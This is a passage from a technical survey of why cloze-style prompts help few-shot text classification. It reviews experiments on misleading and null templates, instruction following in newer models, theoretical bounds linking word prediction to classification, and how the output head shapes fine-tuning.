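Results for the misleading templates are less consistent. ALBERT does worse with questions about related tasks than with questions about unrelated ones, whereas T0 does the opposite. Webson and Pavlick report that each model does significantly better with instructive templates than with at least one kind of misleading template, but their significance table shows no such difference for the smallest T5 (770 million parameters). The label words have a larger effect than the template's wording. T0 learns much faster with the question "Does the paragraph start with 'the'?" and the labels "yes" and "no" than with a correct instruction and the labels "cat" and "dog". A person would find the second combination easier, since it only requires learning which animal stands for which answer.

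The irrelevant templates still have the format of a yes/no question. To match the instructive templates, each puts the second sentence in quotation marks and adds a question mark. Apart from the remark about zoning, the prompt is still a passage, a quoted claim followed by a question mark, and a "yes" or "no" to fill in. When Webson and Pavlick removed the quotation marks and question marks, accuracy with the irrelevant templates fell substantially for ALBERT and T0, but not for T5. Removing them from the instructive templates did not lower accuracy. ALBERT and T0 therefore do seem to use the added text, but the format of a yes/no question is nearly as useful to them as the question itself. Webson and Pavlick caution that punctuation doesn't explain everything, since most of the misleading templates also have question marks.

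Testing comprehension after training can also mislead, because the training examples may teach the model not to take the instruction literally. Suppose a reader sees 32 examples in which the answer to "Is this French?" is "yes" whenever the second sentence follows from the first. A sensible reader would understand the question but stop taking it literally, and would score well on entailment. Equal accuracy under good and bad instructions therefore shows that the model didn't need the instruction to learn the task, but not that it couldn't understand it.

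Tests without labelled examples avoid this problem, but in 2021 they worked only with the T0 family, because other models scored barely above chance. T0++ reached 78% on RTE with the template "Is this grammatically correct?", the same score as with the instructive template "Are we justified in saying that…?" Nearly every sentence in RTE is grammatical, so a model that answered the grammar question would have scored 52.7%, and T0++ evidently answered the entailment question. This is better evidence that a model can disregard its instruction, although T0++ still did significantly better on average with instructive templates than with each of the other kinds.

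### Leaving out the template

If the wording matters so little, the template might be unnecessary. In *Cutting Down on Prompts and Parameters*, Logan, Balažević and colleagues (2022) recommend dropping it. They tested null templates, which contain no added wording, with ordinary label words on eight tasks, using 16 examples per class and ten random seeds. They called the results competitive with hand-written templates. Webson and Pavlick, however, report that null templates do far worse than every other kind.

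The averages over the eight tasks are closer to Logan and colleagues' view. These averages mix accuracy and F1 scores and count only the first of MNLI's two test sets. With RoBERTa, the head averages 61.3, the null template 69.9 and the hand-written template 72.1. With ALBERT, the averages are 58.1, 70.0 and 74.2. The null template, which adds no text, achieves around three-quarters of the hand-written template's gain over the head.

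The effect varies widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On BoolQ, the full template adds "Question:" and "Answer:" to the input, and without these ALBERT falls from 73.5 to 53.7, about the same as with a classification head. On film reviews, dropping "It was" lowers RoBERTa's score by 8.8 points but ALBERT's by only 1.7. For entailment, the hand-written template is little more than a question mark, the blank and a comma, so the comparison tests punctuation more than an explanation of the task. RoBERTa still drops from 68.8 to 54.6 on RTE without the template.

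That drop on RTE seems to come from a training problem more than a need for punctuation. When Logan and colleagues trained only the bias terms, which make up about 0.1% of RoBERTa's weights, the null template scored 65.4 on RTE and the hand-written one 64.9. Across all eight tasks, they averaged 72.5 and 72.6. A suitable training method therefore makes the template almost unnecessary for RoBERTa. The template still matters for ALBERT, which averages 65.4 without one and 74.2 with one under bias-only training.

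This difference between models explains part of the disagreement, because Webson and Pavlick's main experiments used ALBERT, T5, T0 and GPT-3 but not RoBERTa. The position of the blank explains another part. On RTE, Logan and colleagues put the blank between the two sentences, where "yes" or "no" can act as a reply to the first and an introduction to the second. Webson and Pavlick tried all six arrangements with ALBERT and reported the results together. From 32 examples on, ALBERT learned nearly as fast with the arrangement that had the blank in the middle as with the average instructive template, but it did much worse with several of the others. For T5, T0 and GPT-3, they used only the two arrangements with the blank at the end.

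Gao and colleagues had already found how much position matters. Their SNLI template puts a question mark, the blank and a comma between the two sentences. Removing the comma lowers accuracy from 77.2 to 74.9. Moving the blank to the end and removing all punctuation lowers it to 65.8. Swapping the two sentences in the original template lowers it the most, to 62.9, because entailment only runs in one direction. The version with the blank at the end is a badly arranged null template, but it still beats the classification head by 17.4 points.

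Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also suspect that some sentence-pair templates work much better than others because of where the blank is, and they found that it works best after the first sentence. The blank's position may explain why, in Logan and colleagues' study, templates they wrote by intuition did worse with RoBERTa than no template at all. For entailment, these templates had the form "Premise: … Hypothesis: … Label: ____", which describes the task clearly but leaves the blank at the end.

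Training set size doesn't explain why the two studies disagree. Sixteen examples per class on RTE is 32 in total, which Webson and Pavlick also tested. Logan and colleagues found null and hand-written templates similarly accurate from 4 to 32 examples per class, with some instability at the low end. In Webson and Pavlick's results for T0, the gap between null and instructive templates grows from about 6 points at 32 examples to about 11 at 128.

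Neither study tuned the order of the inputs. Logan and colleagues say in their 2021 preprint that they chose it arbitrarily and that null templates might do better with tuning. On MNLI, accuracy on a small development set was a good predictor of which order would do best on the test set. Someone with 32 labelled examples can probably find a good position for the blank, which is easier than finding a good sentence.

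### Keeping only the word-prediction format

Logan and colleagues removed the template and used random vocabulary entries as label words, which left only a mask symbol and the pre-trained output layer predicting a word there. This still did significantly better than the classification head on three tasks with RoBERTa and on five with ALBERT. They concluded that part of the advantage comes from this basic set-up.

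The PERFECT method of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also replaces the vocabulary vectors with random class vectors. The full method freezes weights and adds modules, which makes it hard to compare with ordinary fine-tuning, but the paper reports a version that leaves out the modules and trains all the weights. Over 12 tasks with 16 examples per class, this version averages 74.7, compared with 69.7 for the standard head and 74.4 for the best hand-written prompt.

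If nothing else differed, the comparison would mean that neither the template nor the label words help on average. But there are two other differences. The method trains with a different loss, which requires only that the right class outscore the others by a set margin. And at test time, instead of using the class vectors it trained, it averages the hidden vectors at the blank over each class's training examples and assigns a new text to the class with the nearest average. Such averages tend to work well with few examples, and a standard head might benefit from them too.

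In the full version of PERFECT, starting the class vectors from real label words instead of random numbers did not help. The average on the six single-sentence tasks was 81.1 with label words and 81.6 with random numbers. Yet in other experiments, using first names or "cat" and "dog" as labels did badly on entailment. A likely explanation is that the model already gives an arbitrary word like "cat" a higher probability in some contexts than in others, and training has to overcome this bias. PERFECT's random vectors start very close to zero, so every class begins with almost the same score. On RTE, where first names did worse than the head, the version of PERFECT without modules scored 61.7, against 56.8 for the head and 62.3 for the best prompt.

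Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Making Pretrained Language Models Good Long-tailed Learners*, took the opposite route, starting from a classification head and adding features of the cloze format until it caught up with cloze prompting. They used the smaller version of BERT and five datasets with between 26 and 119 classes, many of them rare. They scored each class separately and averaged the scores (macro F1), so that rare classes counted as much as common ones.

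Each head tested has an extra layer between the start marker's vector and the class scores. A head with a ReLU layer, which sets negative values to zero, averaged 59.8, while the cloze format averaged 70.4. Giving this head the cloze input, so that it read the blank in a template, lowered its score to 58.9. Adding layer normalization to the original head instead raised its score to 67.1. Layer normalization, which is also part of BERT's word-prediction layer, rescales a vector's entries to a standard mean and spread and then applies learned adjustments. Copying those adjustments from the pre-trained model raised the score to 68.7. That is within 1.7 points of the cloze format, although the head used neither a template nor label words and still read the start marker.

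Zhang and colleagues conclude that the output layer's structure and pre-trained parameters matter much more than the input's format. That is a reasonable reading for rare classes in a large dataset. Moving the head from the start marker to the blank did not help, which counts against the suspicion that the head fails mainly because it reads the start marker. But most of the improvement comes from one dataset of news topics, where the score rose from 56.2 to 82.0, and average overall accuracy barely changed.

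The evidence from small training sets is weaker. With 32 examples on three tasks, the ReLU head averaged 56.2, the head with pre-trained normalization 60.9 and the cloze format 63.3. On RTE, the head with pre-trained normalization scored 55.0 and the cloze format 51.8, but both are close to chance. The cloze format clearly worked only on Chinese product reviews, where it scored 77.3 and the head with pre-trained normalization 68.7, but results on that task varied widely from run to run.

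Zhang and colleagues tried to read the blank with a new head and failed, which seems at odds with PERFECT's success. PERFECT multiplies the blank's vector directly by the class vectors, whereas Zhang and colleagues' head first passes it through a new layer that has to learn from the same labels. The blank's vector may be useful only if no untrained layer comes between it and the classes. This is a guess, because the two studies also differ in model size, data and loss.

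### Do current models follow the meaning of a prompt?

Webson and Pavlick tested models from 2019 to 2021. Most models used today have been trained extensively to follow instructions, so the finding that a prompt's meaning hardly matters could be out of date.

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) tested this in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* with instructions that reverse a familiar task. They asked five Qwen3.5 models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, to give the opposite of a text's sentiment, choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, or give twice the answer to a sum. For sentiment, they compared the model's scores for "positive" and "negative" as the first word of its reply, which is how a cloze classifier chooses. They gave the models no labelled examples. They measured how often a model still gave the usual answer, counting only the items it got right under the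 usual instruction.

On film reviews, the smallest model ignored the reversal 94% of the time and the largest 9%. On school science questions, the figures were 80% and 0.5%. Failures did not fall steadily with size, however. On film reviews, the model with 4 billion parameters failed 37% of the time and the one with 9 billion failed 50%. Wording also mattered a great deal at these sizes. On sentences from financial news, the 9-billion model's failure rate had a standard deviation of 47 percentage points across three phrasings. The largest model was also worse than the 9-billion one at doubling the answers in one set of arithmetic problems, failing 18% of the time compared with 5%.

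The smallest Qwen models behave much like T0++, which answered the entailment question regardless of what the template asked. The largest mostly follows the instruction, so the older finding no longer holds for instruction-trained models of that size when there are no labelled examples. The study covers only one model family, and 27 billion parameters is modest by current standards. Models elsewhere still have some trouble with unusual requests. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) describes a marked drop in performance when instructions go against a model's training habits, for example by forbidding bullet points.

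In *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, Lim and Lim (2025) gave instruction-trained models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with and without an instruction such as "Pick the correct option (A, B, C, or D). Respond with only the letter." Removing the instruction lowered average accuracy by 1.9 points when numbers marked the options, 5.7 with letters (not a significant difference) and 10.8 with Roman numerals. The choice of labels made a larger difference. With the instruction in place, 20 models averaged 63.1% with numbers, 42.2% with letters and 32.6% with Roman numerals.

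This resembles the older result that label words matter more than the template, but the cause is probably different. Lim and Lim counted an answer as correct only if the output matched the label exactly, so a model got no credit for choosing the right option but writing it in another form. One version of Phi-3 scored 64% with numbers and almost zero with letters, a gap that can't reflect what it knew about the questions. A cloze classifier would not lose points this way, because it compares only the scores of the permitted labels.

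None of these three studies trained a model on a few labelled examples with good and bad templates, as Webson and Pavlick did, so their fine-tuning result remains untested on current models. It may well be weaker there, because a model that obeys a reversed instruction would start training with its answers reversed, and the first labelled examples would have to correct that before it could learn anything else.

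## Why word predictions already carry the label

A cloze classifier can favour the right class before anyone trains it on the task, even though in pre-training the model only learns to predict missing or upcoming words, without sentiment labels. Several theorists have tried to explain why skill at predicting words should help with classification. They mostly study frozen models, whose weights are unchanged since pre-training, to separate what the model can already do from what fine-tuning adds.

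### Classification as sentence completion

Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020) begin *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* with a thought experiment. Someone who knew the true probability p\*(v | s) that word v comes next after any text s could use it to sort film reviews into positive and negative. One method is to compare the probabilities of ":)" and ":(" after the review. Another is to add "This movie is" after the review and compare the probabilities of adjectives such as "good" and "boring".

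Both methods are linear classifiers on the word probabilities. Each word v gets a weight c_v, which is positive if the word suggests praise, negative if it suggests a complaint, and zero otherwise. The sign of the total gives the class:

score(s) = Σ_v c_v p\*(v | s)

A cloze classifier that chooses between "great" and "terrible" picks whichever word is more probable, so it makes the same decisions as a linear classifier that gives those words weights of 1 and −1.

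Saunshi and colleagues call a task (τ, B)-natural if some set of weights, none larger than B in absolute value, achieves an average loss of at most τ on it. The loss can be the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y × score), where y is +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. This loss is zero only when the score has the correct sign and an absolute value of at least 1. A classifier that always gives a score of zero has a loss of 1.

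The limit B matters because word probabilities are small. In the invented review example from the first section, the model gave "terrible" a probability of 4% and "great" 0.54%. With weights of 1 for "great" and −1 for "terrible", the score is about −0.035, which has the right sign but a hinge loss of 0.965. The cloze classifier's softmax over the label words divides each word's probability by their combined probability, 0.0454, which gives class probabilities of 0.12 and 0.88. Dividing the score by the same number gives the difference between them, −0.76. A linear classifier needs weights of about 22 and −22 to produce that score, so B is 22.

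### The square-root bound

A real model outputs estimates p(v | s) instead of the true probabilities. Saunshi and colleagues prove that for a (τ, B)-natural task

loss ≤ τ + √(2B²ε/γ)

The left side is the loss of the best linear classifier that takes the model's word probabilities as input. ε is the model's average cross-entropy on pre-training text minus the lowest value any model could reach. γ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the pre-training text covers the task. Every text must be at least γ times as common in pre-training as in the task. If the task's reviews make up a thousandth of the pre-training text, γ is 0.001.

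The proof keeps the weights that solve the task with the true probabilities and asks how much the loss can rise when the model's estimates replace them. For each text, the score changes by

d(s) = Σ_v c_v [p(v | s) − p\*(v | s)]

**From loss to probability error.** The hinge loss never changes by more than the score does, so the average loss rises by at most the average of |d|. By Jensen's inequality, that average is at most the square root of the average of d².

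The model's error ε is an average over pre-training text, but the classifier runs only on the task's texts. In the worst case, the model makes all its errors on those texts. They make up at least a share γ of the pre-training text, so the average of d² over the task is at most 1/γ times its average over pre-training.

No weight exceeds B, so d is at most B times the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. By Pinsker's inequality, the square of that sum is at most twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The average of this divergence over pre-training text is the model's excess cross-entropy, which is at most ε. The average of d² is therefore at most 2B²ε, and combining the steps gives the bound.

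If ε = 0.01, γ = 1 and B = 1, the added term is √0.02, or about 0.14, so the guarantee is useful if τ is small. With B = 10, the term is about 1.4 and the guarantee is useless, because a classifier that always outputs zero has a hinge loss of 1. Poor coverage also makes the guarantee useless. With the same ε, B = 1 and γ = 0.001, the added term is about 4.5.

So the bound won't predict the accuracy of an actual classifier. Saunshi and colleagues also prove a sharper version, in which γ depends on the particular model's errors. If those errors follow the same pattern on reviews as on other text, this γ is close to 1 even when reviews are rare. But nobody can compute the errors directly, because the true word probabilities are unknown.

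The bound is more useful for showing which quantities matter. A lower ε should make word predictions better for classification, which fits the earlier finding that RoBERTa's better pre-training helped cloze classifiers more than heads in most cases. However, the theorem is about models that predict the next word, so applying it to RoBERTa is an extrapolation. Saunshi and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models from scratch on film and product reviews, and found that classification loss across checkpoints followed a square-root curve as word prediction improved. This is a fairly weak test, because they fitted the curve's constants to the same points.

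### Why a prompt lowers B

Saunshi and colleagues give an informal argument for what sets B. They divide the vocabulary in two. Indicative words, such as "boring", settle the label by themselves: once the next word is known, the review adds nothing. Irrelevant words, such as "very", leave the odds where the review had put them. Let α be the total probability of the indicative words after a text, and assume it is about the same for every text. Averaging over all possible next words gives

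p(positive | s) ≈ Σ p(positive | v) p\*(v | s) + (1 − α) p(positive | s)

where the sum covers the indicative words. Solving for p(positive | s) means dividing the sum by α, so the weights can be as large as 1/α. B is therefore about 1/α, and τ is at most four times the error rate of the best possible classifier.

After a finished review, the most likely next words are ones that start a sentence, such as "The". Suppose the indicative words together have a probability of 2%, so that B is 50. If adding "This movie is" raises that probability to 40%, B falls to 2.5. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 1, the added term in the bound drops from 7.1 to 0.35. These percentages are invented, but a real prompt of this kind would very likely lower B too.

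On this account, a template only has to make informative words likely at the blank, even if it doesn't describe the task. Webson and Pavlick's irrelevant templates can still make "yes" and "no" likely, which may partly explain why they worked as well as real instructions.

The bound also suggests a drawback of prompting that Saunshi and colleagues don't discuss. A prompt changes the texts the model has to handle, so γ depends on how often reviews followed by that prompt occur in pre-training. An awkward template could lower B and still weaken the guarantee by lowering γ. That would fit the weak cloze result on TREC, which used an unnatural template, but nobody has measured γ for such templates.

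### What frozen GPT-2 features contain

To test the idea, Saunshi and colleagues froze the small version of GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and trained linear classifiers on different outputs of the model. They used the full training sets, with 6,920 sentences from film reviews (SST) and about 120,000 news articles labelled by topic (AG News), so the experiment measures what information the outputs contain, not how few labels a classifier needs to use it.

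| What the classifier reads | SST | SST with prompt | AG News | AG News with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hidden vector h at the last token (768 numbers) | 87.5 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 91.1 |
| The average word vector, weighted by predicted probability (768) | 83.3 | 87.3 | 84.6 | 88.2 |
| Probabilities of chosen words (30 at most) | 82.6 | 85.4 | 83.8 | 86.1 |
| Probabilities of one or two words per class | 78.7 | 79.1 | 75.4 | 75.1 |
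| Random mixtures of all word probabilities (768) | 67.5 | 76.4 | 58.5 | 63.7 |
| For comparison: the whole model fine-tuned | 91.4 | 92.3 | 94.5 | 94.4 |

The prompts were "This movie is" and "This article is about". For SST, the chosen words were the two emoticons and 12 adjectives, including "charming", "flawed" and "boring". They count as up to 30 tokens because GPT-2 has separate tokens for a word with and without a space before it.

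The probabilities of about 30 words are enough to classify 82.6% of the film reviews correctly, or 85.4% with the prompt. Random mixtures do far worse even though they contain 768 numbers, so the choice of words matters. This supports the claim that the model's predictions for a few relevant words already contain much of the information needed to label a review.

The prompt also helps roughly as the theory implies. It adds 2.8 points on SST when the classifier uses the chosen words and 1.9 when it uses the hidden vector. On three other sentiment datasets, Saunshi and colleagues used the prompt "The sentiment is" and compared two pairs of class words. With "positive" and "negative", the prompt raised accuracy by 4.7 to 8.0 points. With emoticons such as ":)", it changed accuracy by less than a point on two of the datasets and raised it by 4.7 points on the third. "Positive" follows "The sentiment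 is" more naturally than ":)" does, so most of this pattern is expected if prompts work by making the indicative words more likely.

When the classifier used the vector at frozen BERT's start marker instead, prompts lowered accuracy on SST from 85.8 to 84.1, raised it on long film reviews from 82.2 to 84.0, and gave no consistent benefit on the other tasks. Unlike BERT's start marker, GPT-2's last-token vector is used to predict the next word, so the prompt directly changes what that vector has to represent.

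However, the theory leaves much of the result unexplained. Its guarantee for models like GPT-2 applies to the average word vector, which scores 83.3 on SST without a prompt, while the hidden vector scores 87.5. Saunshi and colleagues show that the guarantee would extend to the hidden vector if the average word vector were a linear function of it. This holds only loosely in GPT-2, where the best linear fit left 28% of the average vector's squared length unexplained on SST and 39% on AG News. They acknowledge that they cannot fully explain why the hidden vector performs better. The hidden vector evidently contains usable information about the label that these summaries of the word predictions lose, so a head trained on it may outperform a cloze classifier once it has enough examples.

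### Does the benefit come from cloze-like pre-training?

Zhang and Hashimoto (2021), in *On the Inductive Bias of Masked Language Modeling*, tested whether a masked language model learns sentiment because pre-training sometimes hides a word like "great" in a review, which amounts to a small sentiment exercise. They did this by controlling which words the model had to restore.

They took the smaller BERT and continued its pre-training on unlabelled text from three tasks: film reviews, news topics, and articles that may be extremely partisan. One version was trained to restore only words from a list relevant to the task, such as sentiment words. A second restored only words outside the list, and a third restored random words, as in ordinary pre-training. They then fine-tuned each version on labelled examples, using only 20 for the reviews and the news topics.

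Restoring only the relevant words gave the best accuracy, so cloze-like practice helps. But the accuracy of random masking was much closer to that of the version that never restored relevant words, which still beat a BERT with no additional pre-training. Most of the benefit of random masking therefore came from predicting words with no obvious connection to the task. Zhang and Hashimoto suggest that predicting such words teaches the model which words in a sentence depend on one another. As evidence, they extracted these dependencies from BERT and recovered 58.7% of the grammatical links in a standard test set, compared with 54.1% for linking neighbouring words.

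This result is consistent with the square-root bound, which doesn't explain how a model learned to predict indicative words well. But it is evidence against the simpler explanation that the model has practised the task itself many times. The experiment is limited because every version started from a BERT that had already gone through ordinary pre-training and could have learned much about sentiment from it.

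### Hidden states that word predictions cannot separate

Saunshi and colleagues assume that a linear function of the word probabilities solves the task. In *Why Do Pretrained Language Models Help in Downstream Tasks?*, Wei, Xie and Ma (2022) instead specify how the text is generated and derive the conditions under which such a function solves the task.

Wei and colleagues assume that texts come from a hidden Markov model. At each step, this random process moves from one hidden state to another with fixed probabilities, then draws a word from the new state's own distribution. Only the words are visible. The label depends on a linear function of the probabilities of the possible initial states, given the text. They also assume that the pre-trained model predicts masked words with exactly the right probabilities.

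The linear head in this analysis reads the model's word probabilities at a blank placed before the text. If W is a matrix with one column per hidden state, containing that state's word distribution, then

word probabilities at the blank = W × (probabilities of the hidden states, given the text)

The head has to undo the multiplication by W, which it can do if W's columns are linearly independent, meaning that no state's word distribution is a weighted combination of the others'. This requires at least as many words as hidden states. Wei and colleagues expect real language to violate that requirement, since models of this type fit language better when they have more states.

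An invented example with only two words, "good" and "bad", shows what goes wrong. In the state *praise*, the process produces "good" 90% of the time, in *complaint* 10%, and in *plot summary* 70%. The label is positive if praise is more probable than complaint. Now compare two reviews:

| | Praise | Complaint | Plot summary | Probability of "good" at the blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.58 |
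| Review B | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.58 |

Review A is positive and Review B is negative, but the model makes the same word prediction for both. A classification head whose only input is this prediction will give both reviews the same output, however many labelled examples it is trained on.

A prompt that rules out plot summary solves the problem. The predicted probability of "good" stays at 0.58 for Review A. For Review B, all the remaining probability goes to complaints, so the probability of "good" falls to 0.10. The rule "positive if 'good' is more likely than 'bad'" now classifies both reviews correctly.

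Wei and colleagues prove a general version of this. A suitable prompt acts as an additional observation that gives some states a probability of zero, so the word distributions have to be linearly independent only for the remaining states. These must include every state relevant to the label. As a technical condition, they must also be exactly the states that the process can reach in one step from some group of starting states.

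They relax the requirements further for text with a long-term memory, where some variables stay fixed while the grammar changes from word to word. In their example, "The cow in the pasture rolled on the grass happily", the memory could store the subject, the location and the sentiment. A word like "the" carries almost no information about these, so an attention head, which selects the positions it reads, skips it and uses more informative ones. A prompt again reduces what the head has to separate, this time to the memory values that matter for the label.

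To test the theory, Wei and colleagues generated text from hidden Markov models with 10 words and between 4 and 30 states, and pre-trained small BERT-style models on it. With 5,000 labelled examples, a trained prompt plus a linear head beat the head alone for every number of states. The gain was especially large with more than 10 states, where the states' word distributions can't all be linearly independent. When the model generating the text also had a memory, an attention head reached nearly 100% accuracy.

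The gain at 4 and 8 states is harder to attribute to this mechanism, since a head alone may already be enough there. Some of the trained prompt's advantage may come from its 20 adjustable vectors, which give the classifier far more parameters than a head on 10 word probabilities has.

This prompt also differs from a written template, because training can set its vectors to any values, whereas "It was ____." is limited to ordinary words. "It was" plausibly makes an evaluation more likely and a plot summary less likely, as the invented prompt does, but the theorem doesn't establish this. The theorem's comparison also differs from the one in the few-shot experiments. Both methods in the theorem train a new head, and even the version without a prompt reads word predictions at a blank instead of the start marker's vector.

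### Few labels and changing weights

Neither theory addresses the shortage of labels that makes cloze prompts attractive. Saunshi and colleagues bound the loss of the best linear classifier, but finding that classifier might take thousands of examples. Wei and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist, but not that 32 examples are enough to find them. The idea of a natural task still suggests why a cloze classifier needs fewer labels, because whoever picks "great" and "terrible" supplies the important weights from their own knowledge of English. Saunshi and colleagues say that classifiers using just two word probabilities need fewer examples than those using all 768 numbers of the hidden vector.

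*Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (Wang, 2026) includes the number of labels in its analysis. The model is again frozen, and a linear head classifies the word at a given position from its context. For example, other place names would also fit the last position in "traveled to Jordan", and together they are evidence that the word names a location. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, so their evidence adds up in roughly one direction, which a linear head can read.

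The trained head's error rate exceeds the best possible one by at most a constant times

(C/n + 2ε/ρ + G + M)^k

where n is the number of labelled examples and ε is again the error in word prediction. ρ is the least total evidence that any context provides through class-related words. It plays a part similar to α above: the less probability these words have, the more a given prediction error matters. G is small if the words for each class have similar vectors, and M is small if the evidence from the words agrees with the actual labels. C is a constant that also depends on how certain one wants to be of the result, and the exponent k lies between ½ and 1.

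More labels shrink only the first term, so the other three limit how good the guarantee can get. Wang tested this in a simulation with an artificial language of 48 words, using 50, 200 and 1,000 labels, and more labels reduced the excess error as expected. But the theorem applies only when n is above a certain threshold, so it may not cover 16 examples per class. Wang also doesn't compare a head with a cloze prompt.

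Other recent theory addresses in-context learning, in which a model performs a task given in the prompt, again without any change to its weights. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that a model trained to predict the next token must learn to adapt to its context, and that its performance on a task in the prompt depends on the mix of tasks in pre-training.

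These theorems take the model's word predictions as given, but in the few-shot comparisons between heads and prompts, all the weights could change, and so could those predictions. Wei and colleagues call the analysis of full fine-tuning a major open question because it requires looking inside the network instead of treating it as a black box. Later work partly addresses this question by extending the idea of a natural task to infinitely wide networks.

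## What each format does to the weights during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change every weight in the network. The output layer determines which way the network's representations first move, and this layer starts with the label words' vectors in the cloze format but with random numbers in a new classification head.

### The first training step

Let h be the hidden vector that the output layer reads, w_k the vector for class k and p_k the predicted probability of that class. Let t_k be 1 for the correct class, y, and 0 for the others. The cross-entropy loss is

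loss = −log p_y = −w_y · h + log Σ_k exp(w_k · h)

The derivative of the first term with respect to h is −w_y, and the derivative of the second is Σ_k p_k w_k. Together they give

gradient on h = Σ_k (p_k − t_k) w_k

Gradient descent moves h the opposite way. With two classes and a learning rate η, the step simplifies to

change in h = η (1 − p_y) (w_y − w_other)

The direction of the step depends only on the class vectors. Its size depends on how wrong the prediction is and how far apart the class vectors are.

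A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose the first coordinate of h measures how favourable a text is, and the second measures something irrelevant, such as formality. The negative review "No reason to watch it." has h = (−1, 1). The vector for "great" is (1, 0) and the one for "terrible" is (−1, 0), which gives "terrible" a probability of 0.88, as in the first section. The learning rate is 1.

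| Vector for positive / vector for negative | p(negative) before the step | Change in h | h after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| "great" (1, 0) / "terrible" (−1, 0) | 0.88 | (−0.24, 0) | (−1.24, 1) |
| Random head A: (0.8, 0.6) / (−0.8, −0.6) | 0.60 | (−0.64, −0.48) | (−1.64, 0.52) |
| Random head B: (−0.6, 0.8) / (0.6, −0.8) | 0.06 | (1.13, −1.51) | (0.13, −0.51) |
| Swapped words: "terrible" (−1, 0) / "great" (1, 0) | 0.12 | (1.76, 0) | (0.76, 1) |

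With the right label words, the step is small and makes the review look slightly more negative. Head A also moves the review in the right direction but needlessly halves its formality score. Head B moves it to the favourable side, and so do the swapped label words, which fits the earlier finding that swapping "great" and "terrible" lowers accuracy more than using "cat" and "dog".

The problem is worse in RoBERTa-large's 1,024 dimensions than in two. A random direction there typically has a cosine of only about 1/32 with any given direction, so almost all of a random head's first push has nothing to do with sentiment.

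In other ways the example exaggerates. A real head's vectors start out short, which weakens the first push, and the head learns at the same time, with each w_k moving by η(t_k − p_k)h. Training also changes the network's weights, not h itself, so a step on one review moves the vectors of other texts too. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, derive a formula for this. To a first approximation, the vector of a text x moves by

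η Σ_i Θ(x, x_i) Σ_k (t_k − p_k) w_k

where the first sum runs over the training texts, and t_k and p_k belong to x_i. Θ(x, x_i) measures how strongly a weight change that moves x_i's vector also moves x's. Texts that resemble the training examples in this sense move a lot, and others hardly move.

### Feature distortion

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) argues that this unevenness can do lasting damage. The paper analyses a simple model whose output is v(b · x), where b extracts a feature from the input x and v is the head.

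In a small example, the model outputs v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where b is the pre-trained feature and v is the head. The correct output is x₁ + x₂, so the pre-trained b = (1, 1) is already perfect and v only has to become 1. Every training example has x₂ = 0. If v trains alone, it reaches 1 and the model is right for every input. If v starts at 0 and trains together with b, gradient descent raises both v and b₁ until their product is 1, at v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.27. With x₂ always 0, b₂ stays at 1. The model then fits all its training data, but it outputs 0.79 instead of 1 for the input (0, 1), because v has adapted to the larger b₁ and b₂ has not changed.

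Kumar and colleagues prove a lower limit on this kind of error for inputs unlike the training data. In their model, the limit holds throughout training, so neither stopping early nor using a tiny learning rate helps. The limit depends on how far the head starts from a good solution, which suggests training the head first with everything else frozen, then fine-tuning the whole network. They prove that this avoids the error when the pre-trained features are perfect.

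The experiments use image classifiers. The table shows average accuracy on six ordinary test sets and on ten that differ from the training data. One of the ten tests a model trained on satellite images of North America with images of Africa and Europe.

| Method | Ordinary test images | Different test images |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with a random head | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Training only the head | 82.9 | 66.2 |
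| Training the head first, then everything | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Compared with training the head alone, fine-tuning the whole model from a random head scored 2.2 points higher on familiar images and 6.9 points lower on unfamiliar ones. Training the head first and then fine-tuning the whole model gave the best average on both. As the theory predicts, fine-tuning from a random head still did worse on unfamiliar images when it was stopped at its best point for them (61.3, against 67.1 for the head alone).

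Kumar and colleagues also measured how far the features moved on a set of animal photographs. The average distance was 0.0188 for familiar images and 0.0167 for unfamiliar ones, but only 0.0011 and 0.0009 when the head was already trained. These measurements clearly support the claim that a trained head protects the features. They give weaker support to the claim that features move more for familiar images, since the distances for the two kinds of image differ by only about a tenth.

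These training sets contain at least 20,000 images, so the experiments give little direct evidence about training on 32 film reviews. But Kumar and colleagues point out that a very small training set may not cover even the ordinary test data. With 32 reviews, nearly every new review differs from the training examples in some respect, so distortion could lower ordinary accuracy too.

Tomihari and Sato fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, the smaller version of RoBERTa, on 13 text classification datasets. Training the classification head first worked better than standard fine-tuning on both familiar and unfamiliar text, and changed the features less. On RTE with LoRA, which trains only added weights, the features moved by 10.6 with a random head and by 4.6 with one trained first.

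They trace part of this to the length of the head's vectors. On RTE, the overall size of the head rose from 0.78 to 31.0 when it trained alone, but only to 0.784 in standard fine-tuning. With longer vectors, a small change in h changes the scores more, so the features need to move less. The near-constant size in standard fine-tuning suggests that most of the adaptation happened in the network, although a head can also change direction without growing. Long vectors can also make the classifier overconfident, but simply rescaling its scores largely corrects this.

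Using a cloze prompt is similar to training the classification head first, except that the class vectors come from pre-training instead of labelled examples. If random starting weights were the head's only problem, training it first should remove most of the prompt's advantage.

### When a small change of weights is enough

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that allows this comparison, although it was designed to find out when fine-tuning changes a model so little that much simpler mathematics can describe it.

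Let f(x; θ) be the score the model gives a class for text x when its weights are θ, and let θ₀ be the pre-trained weights. The gradient ∇f(x; θ) lists how much the score would change for a small change in each weight. Malladi and colleagues say training shows kernel behaviour if it has two properties.

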